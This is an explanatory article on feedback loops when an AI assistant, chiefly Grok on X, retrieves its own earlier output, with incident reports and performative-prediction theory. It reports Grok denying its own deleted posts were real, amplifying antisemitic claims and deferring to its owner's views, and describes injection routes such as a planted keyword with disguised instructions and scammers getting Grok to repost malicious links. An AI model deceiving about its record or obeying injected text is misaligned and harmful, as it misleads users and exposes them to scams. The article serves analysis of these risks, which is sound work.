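# Feedback loops when an AI assistant reads the platform it posts to

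## How an assistant comes to read its own output

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Most people use assistants in private, where only the person who asks sees the answer. A few assistants also have public accounts on social media platforms, and some of these search the same platform for information when they write an answer. The search results can then include their earlier answers and what people wrote about those answers. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input.

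The best-documented case is Grok, an assistant on X (formerly Twitter) from Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) date Grok's integration into X to 7 March 2025. They contrast it with assistants such as Meta AI on Instagram, whose conversations stay between the user and the assistant.

### How Grok answers a post

A user can ask Grok a question by replying to a post and including the handle @grok. The request is often as short as "is this true?", which can't be understood without the post above it, so the model also receives the earlier posts in the conversation, called the thread context. About four in five of the requests that Bobek and colleagues sampled were replies in existing threads.

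The model may then run a search. X states on its Grok help page that Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web before it answers. Fetching texts at the moment of answering is called retrieval, and using them to answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG exists because a model has no information about events after its training ends unless someone supplies it. The text that the search returns limits how good the answer can be.

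xAI published an example of such a search. A user half remembered a viral post about a word puzzle. Grok searched X by keyword within a range of dates, first for posts with at least 100 likes and then for posts with at least 500, and found one with 89,123 likes that fitted the description. Filtering by likes is sensible for finding a viral post, but for a question of fact it would favour whatever had spread furthest, whether or not it was true.

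The assistant posts its answer publicly under the request. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found a median delay of 59 seconds for fact-checking requests in January and February 2026. Bobek and colleagues measured a delay of 2.68 minutes for requests of all kinds in the spring of 2025.

### One false claim, followed round the loop

Suppose a footbridge in Eastmere, an invented town, collapses on a Monday morning. At nine o'clock someone posts a photograph, and another user tags Grok to ask whether anybody knew the bridge was unsafe. Grok's search finds an old council report on a different bridge, in a town with a similar name. A minute later Grok replies that the Eastmere bridge failed a safety inspection in 2023, although nobody inspected it that year.

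Ten minutes later, a third user, who assumes the model's reply was correct, asks in the same thread who allowed the bridge to stay open after the inspection. The model's input now includes both its own reply and a question based on it, so the model can make another mistake without searching for anything.

During the day, people share a screenshot of the first reply. An account with a large following posts "They knew since 2023" without mentioning Grok. Other users object that they can find no such inspection, but their posts contain the same words, so a keyword search will find those too. In the evening, a local news site, whose reporter has seen the posts but not the inspection records, reports that residents want to know why the bridge stayed open after a failed inspection.

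On Tuesday, someone in an unrelated thread asks Grok whether the bridge had failed an inspection. The search returns forty posts and a news article, and Grok answers that, according to multiple reports, it had failed. This reply looks much better supported than the first, although nobody has learned anything new about the bridge since.

Every step in this story goes wrong, but that need not happen in real cases. The reporter might phone the council, or the search might put a correction at the top, and corrections can spread through the loop the same way errors do. But the full loop has occurred publicly at least once. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about its own earlier posts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's statement on his blog.

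Readers will have trouble noticing when this happens. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches. Someone who reads that "reports indicate" a failed inspection can't tell that the reports lead back to Grok.

### Circular reporting

Journalists and intelligence analysts have long known a human version of this problem, called circular reporting, in which a source seems to be confirmed by texts that copied it. Eric Randall described a well-known case in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (*The New Yorker*, 2014). In July 2008 a student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. The name later appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago's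 press, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for it.

Counting copies of a report as independent evidence is misleading. Suppose a claim starts at odds of one to four, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three, so five of them bring the odds to about 61 to one in favour. Five copies of a single report justify only one multiplication, which brings the odds to three to four, so the claim is still more likely false than true. A person or language model counting reports therefore needs to know which ones are copies.

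A platform assistant can be both the first source of a claim and its later reader, and a loop that took a couple of years in the aardvark case can close in a day. Wikipedia keeps a public history of who added which words and when, but a page of search results doesn't record where a claim began.

### Three routes back

Thread context is the fastest route. Once Grok has replied in a thread, the next person who tags it further down sends that reply back to the model, perhaps within a minute or two. Anyone who can reply in the thread has some control over what the model receives. The operator controls how much of the conversation to pass on and how the model should treat it, and a careless instruction can do harm. In a statement quoted by Willison, the @grok account partly blamed its offensive replies of July 2025 on instructions that made Grok adhere to earlier posts in a thread.

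Retrieval can bring a reply from one thread into another, to a user who never saw the first, for as long as the post or text derived from it remains findable. The retrieval loop is this cycle in which published output returns through search and shapes the next answer, without the model being retrained. It can take minutes if the search finds a fresh post, or days if the claim first passes through the press. The model chooses the search terms and the search system ranks the results, but anyone can supply the text. In February 2025 Willison described a demonstration by a user named Fabian Stelzer, who had posted a made-up keyword together with disguised instructions. When a prompt contained the keyword, Grok 3 answered with a haiku praising an AI product called Glif.

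Training returns output to the assistant much more slowly, usually after months, because the company must first collect the data, train a new model and release it. X's help page states that the company may use public posts, as well as people's exchanges with Grok and the results, to train later models. The company decides what goes in, though users can opt out. The best-known danger of this loop is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of a model learns mainly from the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first and the output becomes narrower and less accurate. In later experiments, the decline largely stopped when generated text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it.

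Every developer that trains on web text faces some form of the training loop, whether or not its chatbot has a public account. Thread context and retrieval set a platform assistant apart. Both work within hours and need no decision by the company, and outsiders can study them by posting something and then asking the assistant a question. To study the training loop, outsiders would have to know what went into the training data.

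On any of these routes, the assistant may receive its own posts (direct return) or what people made of them, such as paraphrases, screenshots, jokes, rebuttals and news articles (indirect return). The difference matters because a platform knows which posts its assistant wrote and could leave them out of the search results. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints a Grok 4 system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. One line requires the model to reject earlier Grok output that appears in results from X or the web if it is "inappropriate or vulgar". The operator evidently expected direct return. But the line would not have stopped the reply about the Eastmere bridge, because that reply was polite.

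Indirect return is harder to block. A person wrote "They knew since 2023" without mentioning Grok, so a filter that looks for the assistant's handle lets it through. After the surname episode, xAI instructed the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour and preferences, and to avoid searching on those subjects. This instruction applies to indirect return too. It is workable for questions about Grok because xAI can supply the answers itself, but the model has to rely on outside sources for a question about a bridge.

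### Three risks

Self-reinforcement means that a claim becomes more likely to be repeated because it has been repeated before, which can happen without ill will from anybody. In the Eastmere case, the claim has reinforced itself if Grok is more likely to assert the failed inspection on Tuesday than it would have been had it posted nothing on Monday. Repetition alone does not show this, because the misleading council report is still there on Tuesday and Grok could make the same mistake afresh. Studies that only count repeated errors therefore cannot distinguish self-reinforcement from a mistake made afresh.

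In coordinated manipulation, several accounts act together to change what the assistant reads and therefore what it says. The false text comes from these accounts rather than from the assistant, which may never have mentioned the subject. Ten people might post that the mayor's brother built the bridge, wait until the search can find their posts, and then ask Grok who built it. They succeed if the answer changes, even if nobody else sees the new answer.

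Amplification is an increase in a claim's reach or credibility with an audience because the assistant repeated it. A single reply can cause it, even if nothing returns to the model. A reply can also make a claim more credible without spreading it much further. Most of Grok's replies have tiny audiences (the median in Bobek and colleagues' sample was 44 views), so a typical reply adds little reach. But a screenshot of that reply may still persuade people who had already seen the claim and doubted it, if they see Grok as a neutral referee.

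One incident can involve all of this. Grok repeats the ten accounts' claim, a screenshot of its reply spreads, and by Wednesday posts about the screenshot appear in the search results. A researcher who finds the claim in Grok's answers on Thursday would have to work out how much of its persistence is due to the ten accounts, which may still be posting, and how much is due to Grok's reply.

### What Grok can read and post in late 2026

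The company behind Grok has changed its name repeatedly, so documents from different months use different names for it. xAI bought X in 2025. In February 2026, Condon and O'Brien reported that Musk was merging xAI with his rocket company SpaceX (*'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'*, 2026), and in July the AI business became SpaceXAI. Reuters reported that Musk announced another change on 4 October, to SpaceXSI (*Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The App Store listing for Grok already uses SpaceXSI. Deutscher reported the release of Grok 4.7 in September (*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

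Grok can read public posts on X and pages on the open web, and the Grok 4 prompt also lists tools for analysing user profiles, links and uploaded files. It cannot draw on posts from private accounts. The opt-out from training covers only the building and fine-tuning of models, so the public posts of someone who has opted out can still turn up in a search. The @grok account answers in public when a user tags it, although Wack and Warren note that at times of high demand it now answers only paying Premium subscribers.

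The operator's current instructions for that account are less certain. SpaceXAI publishes prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the @grok account, but as of September 2026 it had not updated them since November 2025, although it was still updating its other code. The current instructions may differ from the published ones.

A separate product, Grok Bot, carries out tasks for individual users. It gained a connection to X in August 2026 (GadgetBond, *Grok Bot now works with X*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* that since October all users have been able to use it to search and analyse posts, for instance to follow a breaking story or compile a weekly summary of an industry. Its summaries go to the person who asked and enter the loop only if that person posts them.

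The search company Perplexity also runs an account on X, AskPerplexity, that users can tag for a public answer, as they do with Grok. Bobek and colleagues left its replies out of their data, and they regard it as an open question whether their findings about Grok hold for other assistants.

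## Incident reports from Grok, Tay and Bing

Much of what the public knows about these loops comes from incidents in which an assistant posts something false or offensive, users save screenshots, journalists write about it, and the company sometimes explains what went wrong. The most informative incidents so far happened within one week in July 2025. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, and by 13 July a newer version of Grok was saying its surname was Hitler, because its searches had found jokes about the first incident.

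### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", and over the weekend xAI changed its system prompt. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the company told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user who said that xAI had also removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results.

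According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company made another change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 7 July, when it updated the code behind the @grok account and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, although xAI had noticed the bad replies that morning. Grok then stopped answering in text and posted only images for a while, before it stopped posting those too.

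On Tuesday, Grok called itself MechaHitler, the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, a user asked it which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok answered that Hitler would. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users prompted it for violent rape stories.

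xAI deleted many of the posts. On Wednesday, as CBS News reported, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which put much of the blame on the users. Late on Friday xAI apologised and blamed its own instructions.

### The instructions that xAI blamed

xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether its behaviour changes. It ended up with three lines, which Willison reproduced on his blog:

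- "You tell it like it is", followed by a clause about having no fear of offending politically correct people
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- a line beginning "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", which also told the model not to repeat what the post already contained.

xAI concluded that these lines had led the model to ignore its core values in some cases for the sake of an engaging reply. They had also made it "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread", including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

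Instructions like these can make a thread more hostile with every reply. Once Grok has matched the tone of a hostile post, the thread contains two hostile posts for it to match the next time someone tags it. xAI described this effect when it wrote that the instructions had made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered. Language models have some tendency to do this even without such instructions. As thezvi points out, a model with its own extreme replies in its context will predict more of the same.

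A thread about films, reprinted by thezvi, shows these steps. A viral post claimed that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know", without saying what. A user asked Grok what this meant, and it listed propaganda, forced diversity and anti-white stereotypes in Hollywood. Another user asked "is this true?", and Grok replied that its own claim was "substantiated by extensive critiques". Someone else asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. When the same user asked what they wanted to achieve, Grok gave theories about their motives.

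The users steered Grok with their questions, so the thread doesn't prove that the model would have reached the same position alone. But by the last question, Grok's input contained several of its own assertions, and no user had offered any evidence. This is self-reinforcement through thread context, over a handful of replies. thezvi places the exchange before the praise of Hitler, so xAI's three lines may not have contributed to it.

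### Johnston's objection

The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's explanation, saying that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok made the first bigoted post in the thread.

Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* describes a thread that fits this objection, though Johnston may have meant another one. A user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a young woman reacted to a sexist comment about women in the military. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and sneered at her surname. Nothing Mediaite reports from the thread before Grok's reply was about Jews or the floods.

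Those details seem to have come from elsewhere on X. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which PolitiFact describes as a troll account, had called children who died at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". The woman in the screenshot was apparently someone else, since NPR found what looks like the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the floods. If the troll's words weren't in the thread, Grok more likely found them by searching X, and some users suspected at the time that it was drawing on far-right troll accounts. If so, a single troll, who may not have had Grok in mind, supplied the false claim, and Grok amplified it by linking it to an unrelated woman.

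CBS News reported that several users told Grok it had the wrong woman. Grok admitted the apparent error on several occasions but then went on making antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. This also fits poorly with xAI's explanation, because a model that simply followed earlier posts should have followed the corrections too. Grok may have copied the tone of a thread more readily than its content, which is roughly what it had been instructed to do. Or its own earlier remarks may have influenced it more than the objections did.

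xAI's explanation can survive most of this. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post accounts for the threads in which users goaded Grok. The instructions to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence could produce a sneer even in a neutral thread. Johnston's objection does more damage to Musk's version, in which users manipulated a compliant chatbot, because the user in the Steinberg thread had only asked who a woman was.

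Neither version explains why the offence took the form of antisemitism. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the models behind chatbots first learn from unfiltered online data, and that xAI's changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. Before xAI published its findings, thezvi doubted that the line about politically incorrect claims could have caused this alone and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model.

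Outsiders had no good way to decide between these explanations. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. Nobody outside the company could therefore have spotted the line in advance or repeated the ablations with the complete prompt.

In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether Grok's rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. If the users had planned it together, the episode would count as coordinated manipulation. The reports describe a lot of goading but contain no evidence that users planned it.

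xAI then revised the prompt. The weekend version had told the model to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and the new one extended this to "media and X users". According to The Decoder, it also told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it.

### "Return your surname and no other text"

Jokes, screenshots and headlines about Grok's posts remained after xAI deleted the posts. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, records several popular posts from 8 July. One, about Musk discovering that he had made MechaHitler, drew more than 11,000 likes in a day and several replies in which Grok called itself by that name. Another account posted a screenshot of replies that xAI had since deleted. News organisations also used the name in their headlines.

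Grok 4 came out that same week. On 13 July Riley Goodside, a subscriber to the $300-a-month version, Grok 4 Heavy, asked it to return its surname and no other text. He posted a screen recording in which it answered "Hitler" in each of five separate chats. Other users confirmed the result, some with the ordinary Grok 4. TechIssuesToday (2025), a small news site that collected these posts, found that some people instead got "smith", "4" or "none".

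Two days later xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so it had searched the internet for one and found the meme about Grok's posts. The loop took at most five days and ran entirely through retrieval. It was indirect, because the text that the search found was largely other people's jokes and reports about the posts, and the model that read this text was newer than the one that had written the posts.

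The loop then seems to have repeated within a day. As users posted about the surname, those posts became searchable too. One user shared a screenshot of Grok's reasoning, the notes the model writes before it answers, which mentioned recent X posts in which Grok 4 Heavy had replied "Hitler" when asked for its surname. The evidence for that answer now included reports of Grok having given it earlier.

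This is good evidence of self-reinforcement rather than a fresh mistake. Nobody had a reason to connect Grok with the surname Hitler until Grok posted about Hitler, so without those posts the search would have found no meme. The explanation also comes from the company that could inspect the searches.

However, TechIssuesToday also saw screenshots in which other companies' chatbots and an earlier Grok gave the same answer. Those chatbots may have searched the same posts, or their users may have prompted them to make the joke, and the screenshots don't show which. The search results for this question were also unusually easy to corrupt, because Grok has no surname and so no accurate page existed to compete with the meme. A search about a well-documented subject would normally return some text that the assistant had not influenced.

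### Searching for Musk's opinions, and for Grok's

The surname was one of two faults that xAI admitted that day, and the other concerned questions of opinion. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) described asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no personal opinions. It then looked up Musk's stance on the web and searched X for his posts with the query "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

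Another user asked Grok 4 the same question and got a different answer. This time the model looked for its own past posts by searching X for the @grok account. It found no recent ones on the subject, so it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", consulted 40 web pages and answered "Palestine". The search returned news sites such as Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN, so there is no sign that an earlier Grok reply decided the answer. But if the account had posted an opinion the week before, the search would probably have found it.

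The wording of the question greatly changed Grok's response. When Willison asked who "one" should support, instead of who Grok supported, the model searched the web three times and X twice, then wrote a long comparison with a table instead of the single word he had demanded. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists similar searches for Musk's views on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango.

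Willison found nothing in the system prompt about Musk's opinions. He guessed that the model inferred whose opinion to look up from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that it had no opinion and looked for what Musk or xAI had said, to align itself with the company. This is retrieval with a single account as the preferred source, not a full loop, because Musk's posts are not Grok's output. The risk is amplification, because readers receive one man's view as the answer of an apparently neutral assistant. It could become a loop if Musk used Grok's answers to form or defend his views.

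xAI changed its prompts in response to both faults, and Willison recorded the wording. For questions of opinion, the new line demanded "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok itself stated that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and xAI later added "even when asked" to it. A note in the prompt, which The Decoder reported, promised a fix to the underlying model as well, so xAI evidently regarded the new wording as a stopgap, whatever its effect.

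The rule against outside sources has a drawback, because those sources are sometimes right about Grok when Grok is wrong. A few days before the Hitler posts, Grok answered a question about Musk and Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. The reply went viral and then disappeared, and Grok later told several users that screenshots of it were fake. Spitfire News had a screen recording of the original (*Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, 2025). According to the Daily Dot (2025), Grok later denied the Hitler posts in the same way. A model has no memory of what its account posted unless someone gives it a record. Once the posts are gone, news reports and screenshots may be the only evidence it can find, and under the new rule it is supposed to distrust them.

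### Tay

Commentators often compare the July episode with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 (Microsoft, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016). Within 24 hours, users had manipulated it into posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft had taken it down.

Microsoft described this as an attack. A spokesperson told the technology magazine eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in the system. Tay is therefore a clearer case of coordinated manipulation than Grok in July 2025, though this judgement relies on Microsoft's account, and the company had reason to blame an attack rather than a design error.

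The posts look alike, but the hostile text reached the two systems differently. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes a promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". This suggests that Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and Microsoft's explanation involves no search. Tay was closer to a very fast training loop, in which users' messages change how the system later answers other people. The effect of an attack on such a system can last after the attackers leave, until the company resets what the system has learned. With retrieval, removing the false posts from the search results should be enough to end the effect.

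### Bing and Bard

The first well-known feedback loop to pass through news reports involved two chatbots from rival companies. On 21 March 2023, the day Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, a user named Juan Buis asked Bard how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already shut it down that day because too few people had adopted it. According to Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023), Bard's source was a joke on the discussion forum Hacker News predicting that Google would close Bard within a year.

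The next morning Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about Bard. Bing replied that Google had shut it down and cited the Windows Central article, whose headline called the claim an obvious mistake. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traces the claim from the joke to Bard, then to a user's tweet, a news article and Bing. Someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2023) credits the Verge article to James Vincent and dates it to 22 March, so the whole sequence took about a day.

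No one in the chain had to believe the claim. The forum user was joking, Buis was testing a chatbot, and Sean Endicott, who wrote the article, was reporting an error. But his article had to repeat the claim to debunk it, as the objections did in the Eastmere example, and Bing evidently matched the repeated words and did not account for the debunking.

Bing's answer changed while Vincent was still writing about the error. Endicott reported the later changes in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat* (2023). After about a day, Bing answered that it could not comment, and later it correctly stated that Google had not shut Bard down. It cited the same article for the correct answer as it had for the false one, but by then Endicott had updated the article to describe Bing's mistake. It is unclear whether the feedback loop corrected the error or Microsoft intervened manually.

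Bard and Bing took in web content through retrieval. Neither chatbot posted in public, but Bard's answer reached the web indirectly when people shared it on Twitter and in the press. The main harm was amplification, because Bing presented a joke as a sourced news item. Endicott complained that readers who saw only the citation might conclude that he had published fake news.

### Malicious links

In September 2025, Nati Tal, a security researcher at Guardio Labs, described a scam that exploited Grok's standing on X. X restricts what advertisers can put in promoted posts, partly to keep out dangerous links. Scammers got Grok to repeat such links in its public replies, according to *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) in The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum where the Bard joke appeared. The promoted posts received hundreds of thousands of views.

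Here the scammer supplies the false or harmful content, the model reads it in the post that someone asks about, and the @grok account republishes it. This is manipulation through thread context. It does not require coordination, since one scammer could do it alone. It is amplification in both senses, because the link reaches people whom the advertising rules would have protected and gains credibility from an account that users consult for facts.

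The problem was still occurring three months after the first reports, when Knowles (2025) covered it for a Chicago television station in *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links* and described it as a scam that most users would never notice.

### Later cases

Grok has continued to make serious errors in public. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists confident falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and the American strikes on Iran, and notes that even X's head of product has corrected Grok on the platform. During breaking news, an assistant that searches X will find many posts and few established facts, so retrieval may well have contributed. But these reports don't show Grok citing its own earlier replies, and the surname incident remains the clearest public case of a complete loop.

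Grok's text can also feed back without going through the @grok account. Grok now edits xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, apparently drawing on news and trending topics from X, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* reported that ChatGPT has cited Grokipedia.

### Frequency and cause

Incident reports can establish that something happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. According to Mantzarlis, tens of thousands of X users ask Grok to check a fact each day. If Grok answered 30,000 such requests a day and went badly wrong in one out of 10,000, it would post three bad replies a day, and within a week there would be enough screenshots for an alarming article. An error rate a hundred times higher might lead to a similar article, because a journalist needs only a handful of examples.

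The examples are not a random sample either. thezvi concedes that those in his post are cherry-picked and partly engineered, since users can try as often as they like to get something outrageous out of Grok and then share only the successes. In the same days, Grok was still giving ordinary answers on other political subjects. The examples also underrepresent dull errors. People save a reply that praises Hitler, but few would save a polite reply that misdates a bridge inspection, and errors of that kind are the most likely to pass into news articles unnoticed.

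A screenshot may also leave out part of what the model received, since messages to Grok can contain instructions that readers don't see. thezvi describes Grok tagging a user known as Pliny the Liberator in an unrelated conversation and referring to a trick he had played on it earlier that day. Pliny could not work out how the model had made the connection. Trying the same question in the Grok app doesn't help much, because the app and the @grok account behave differently. According to all the reports thezvi had seen, only the public account praised Hitler that Tuesday.

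Many users asked the assistant to explain its answer after the surname episode, but a model has no reliable access to the causes of its own output and will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The visible reasoning is more useful because it lists the searches the model ran, though it doesn't show how much each result changed the answer. Willison's trace includes Musk's posts among the results Grok saw before answering "Israel", but it doesn't show what Grok would have answered without them.

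Even less is publicly known about the training route. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored xAI zero on disclosing which data from its own products it uses to build models. If a future Grok called itself MechaHitler without searching, outsiders could not tell whether it had learned the name from posts on X, users' conversations with Grok or news coverage.

A company that keeps full logs could answer many of these questions. It could rerun the requests from 8 July with Grok's own earlier replies removed from the threads and count how many of the hateful answers disappear. It could do the same with the search results behind the surname. xAI varied the instructions in its ablations, and in its statement it reported no test that varied the posts. Researchers without the logs have to build their own model and search index, where they control what is fed back in.

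## Theory: predictions that change their own data

A feedback loop can die out, settle at some level or keep growing, depending mainly on how strongly a system's output changes its later input and how much of that input comes from elsewhere. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, analyzes these outcomes for models that a company retrains on data the models have influenced. It fits the training loop well, but the retrieval loop needs a different version because nobody retrains the assistant between posts.

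*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "performative prediction" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I promise", that does something instead of describing something. A performative prediction likewise affects the outcome it predicts, making it more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. A false reply from an assistant can also have opposite effects, since some people will copy it and others will post corrections.

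### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave the theory its standard form in *Performative Prediction*, first presented in 2020. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once a company puts the model into use, the distribution of new data may depend on θ. They write this distribution as D(θ) and call the function from θ to D(θ) the distribution map. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution is the same for every θ.

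A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ affects both the predictions and the data, so a model can be good in two ways. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each judged on the data that result from its own deployment.

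Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and every percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, because it makes the true chance 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which makes the true chance about 77%. This forecast is wrong by almost seven points, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

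In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, where a model lowers its loss by finding patterns in the data, from steering, where it does so by pushing the data towards its predictions. They also discuss performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. Later posts may agree with an assistant only because its answer steered the people who read it, so their agreement is a poor test of its accuracy.

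### Retraining until nothing changes

Companies usually retrain their models when the data shift. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this called repeated risk minimization. The company puts a model with parameters θ into use, collects data from D(θ), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and repeats the process with the new model.

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, its loss on an outcome y is (y − θ)², and the outcomes have a mean of 1 + 0.5θ. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, so each retraining sets θ to 1 plus half its previous value. Starting from 0, the model predicts 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the predictions approach 2. At that point the outcomes have a mean of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the model is right on average and comparing its predictions with current data would show no bias. But the model's own predictions raised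 the mean to 2, and it would have stayed at 1 if the model had kept predicting 0.

Whether retraining settles down like this depends on three quantities:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing θ by some amount moves the distribution by at most ε times that amount. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one must shift the probability in one of them to obtain the other. In the example, raising θ by 1 shifts all outcomes by 0.5, so ε is 0.5.
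- The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of θ, it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. It then has a single lowest point.
- The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β times any change in θ or in the data point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β. This is because each round of retraining shrinks the gap between any two starting models to at most εβ/γ times its previous size. For squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε only has to be below 1. If the outcomes had a mean of 1 + 1.5θ instead, the successive predictions would be 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit.

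Convergence also depends on the other conditions. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is tiny. A stable point may also not exist. For example, if every outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Researchers have tested the theorem in simulations, typically with a real dataset of borrowers and an invented formula for how borrowers respond to a credit-scoring model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that recorded a distribution map in the real world, so nobody yet knows ε for a social media platform.

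### A fixed model in a changing world

In the Eastmere example, Grok's parameters were the same on Tuesday as on Monday, and only the posts it could find had changed. The original theory cannot describe this, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, no matter when a company deploys it. Under that assumption, an unchanged assistant would find the same mix of posts every day.

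A second mismatch is that an assistant isn't minimising a loss on the posts it reads. Retraining picks the θ with the lowest loss, so the shape of the loss function decides whether the process converges. When an assistant reads forty posts and writes a reply, its response to them depends on its earlier training and its instructions, and researchers can only find out how it responds by testing it.

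The terms *reading* and *writing*, from *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026), are useful names for this difference. The paper studies models that keep learning while in use. Reading means processing text without changing the model's parameters, and writing means updating the parameters and keeping the update. In models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, writing from the model's own generated text made its later predictions of real text worse. This result doesn't carry over to the retrieval loop, which involves only reading. When an assistant searches a platform, its parameters don't change, but the platform still holds its earlier answers.

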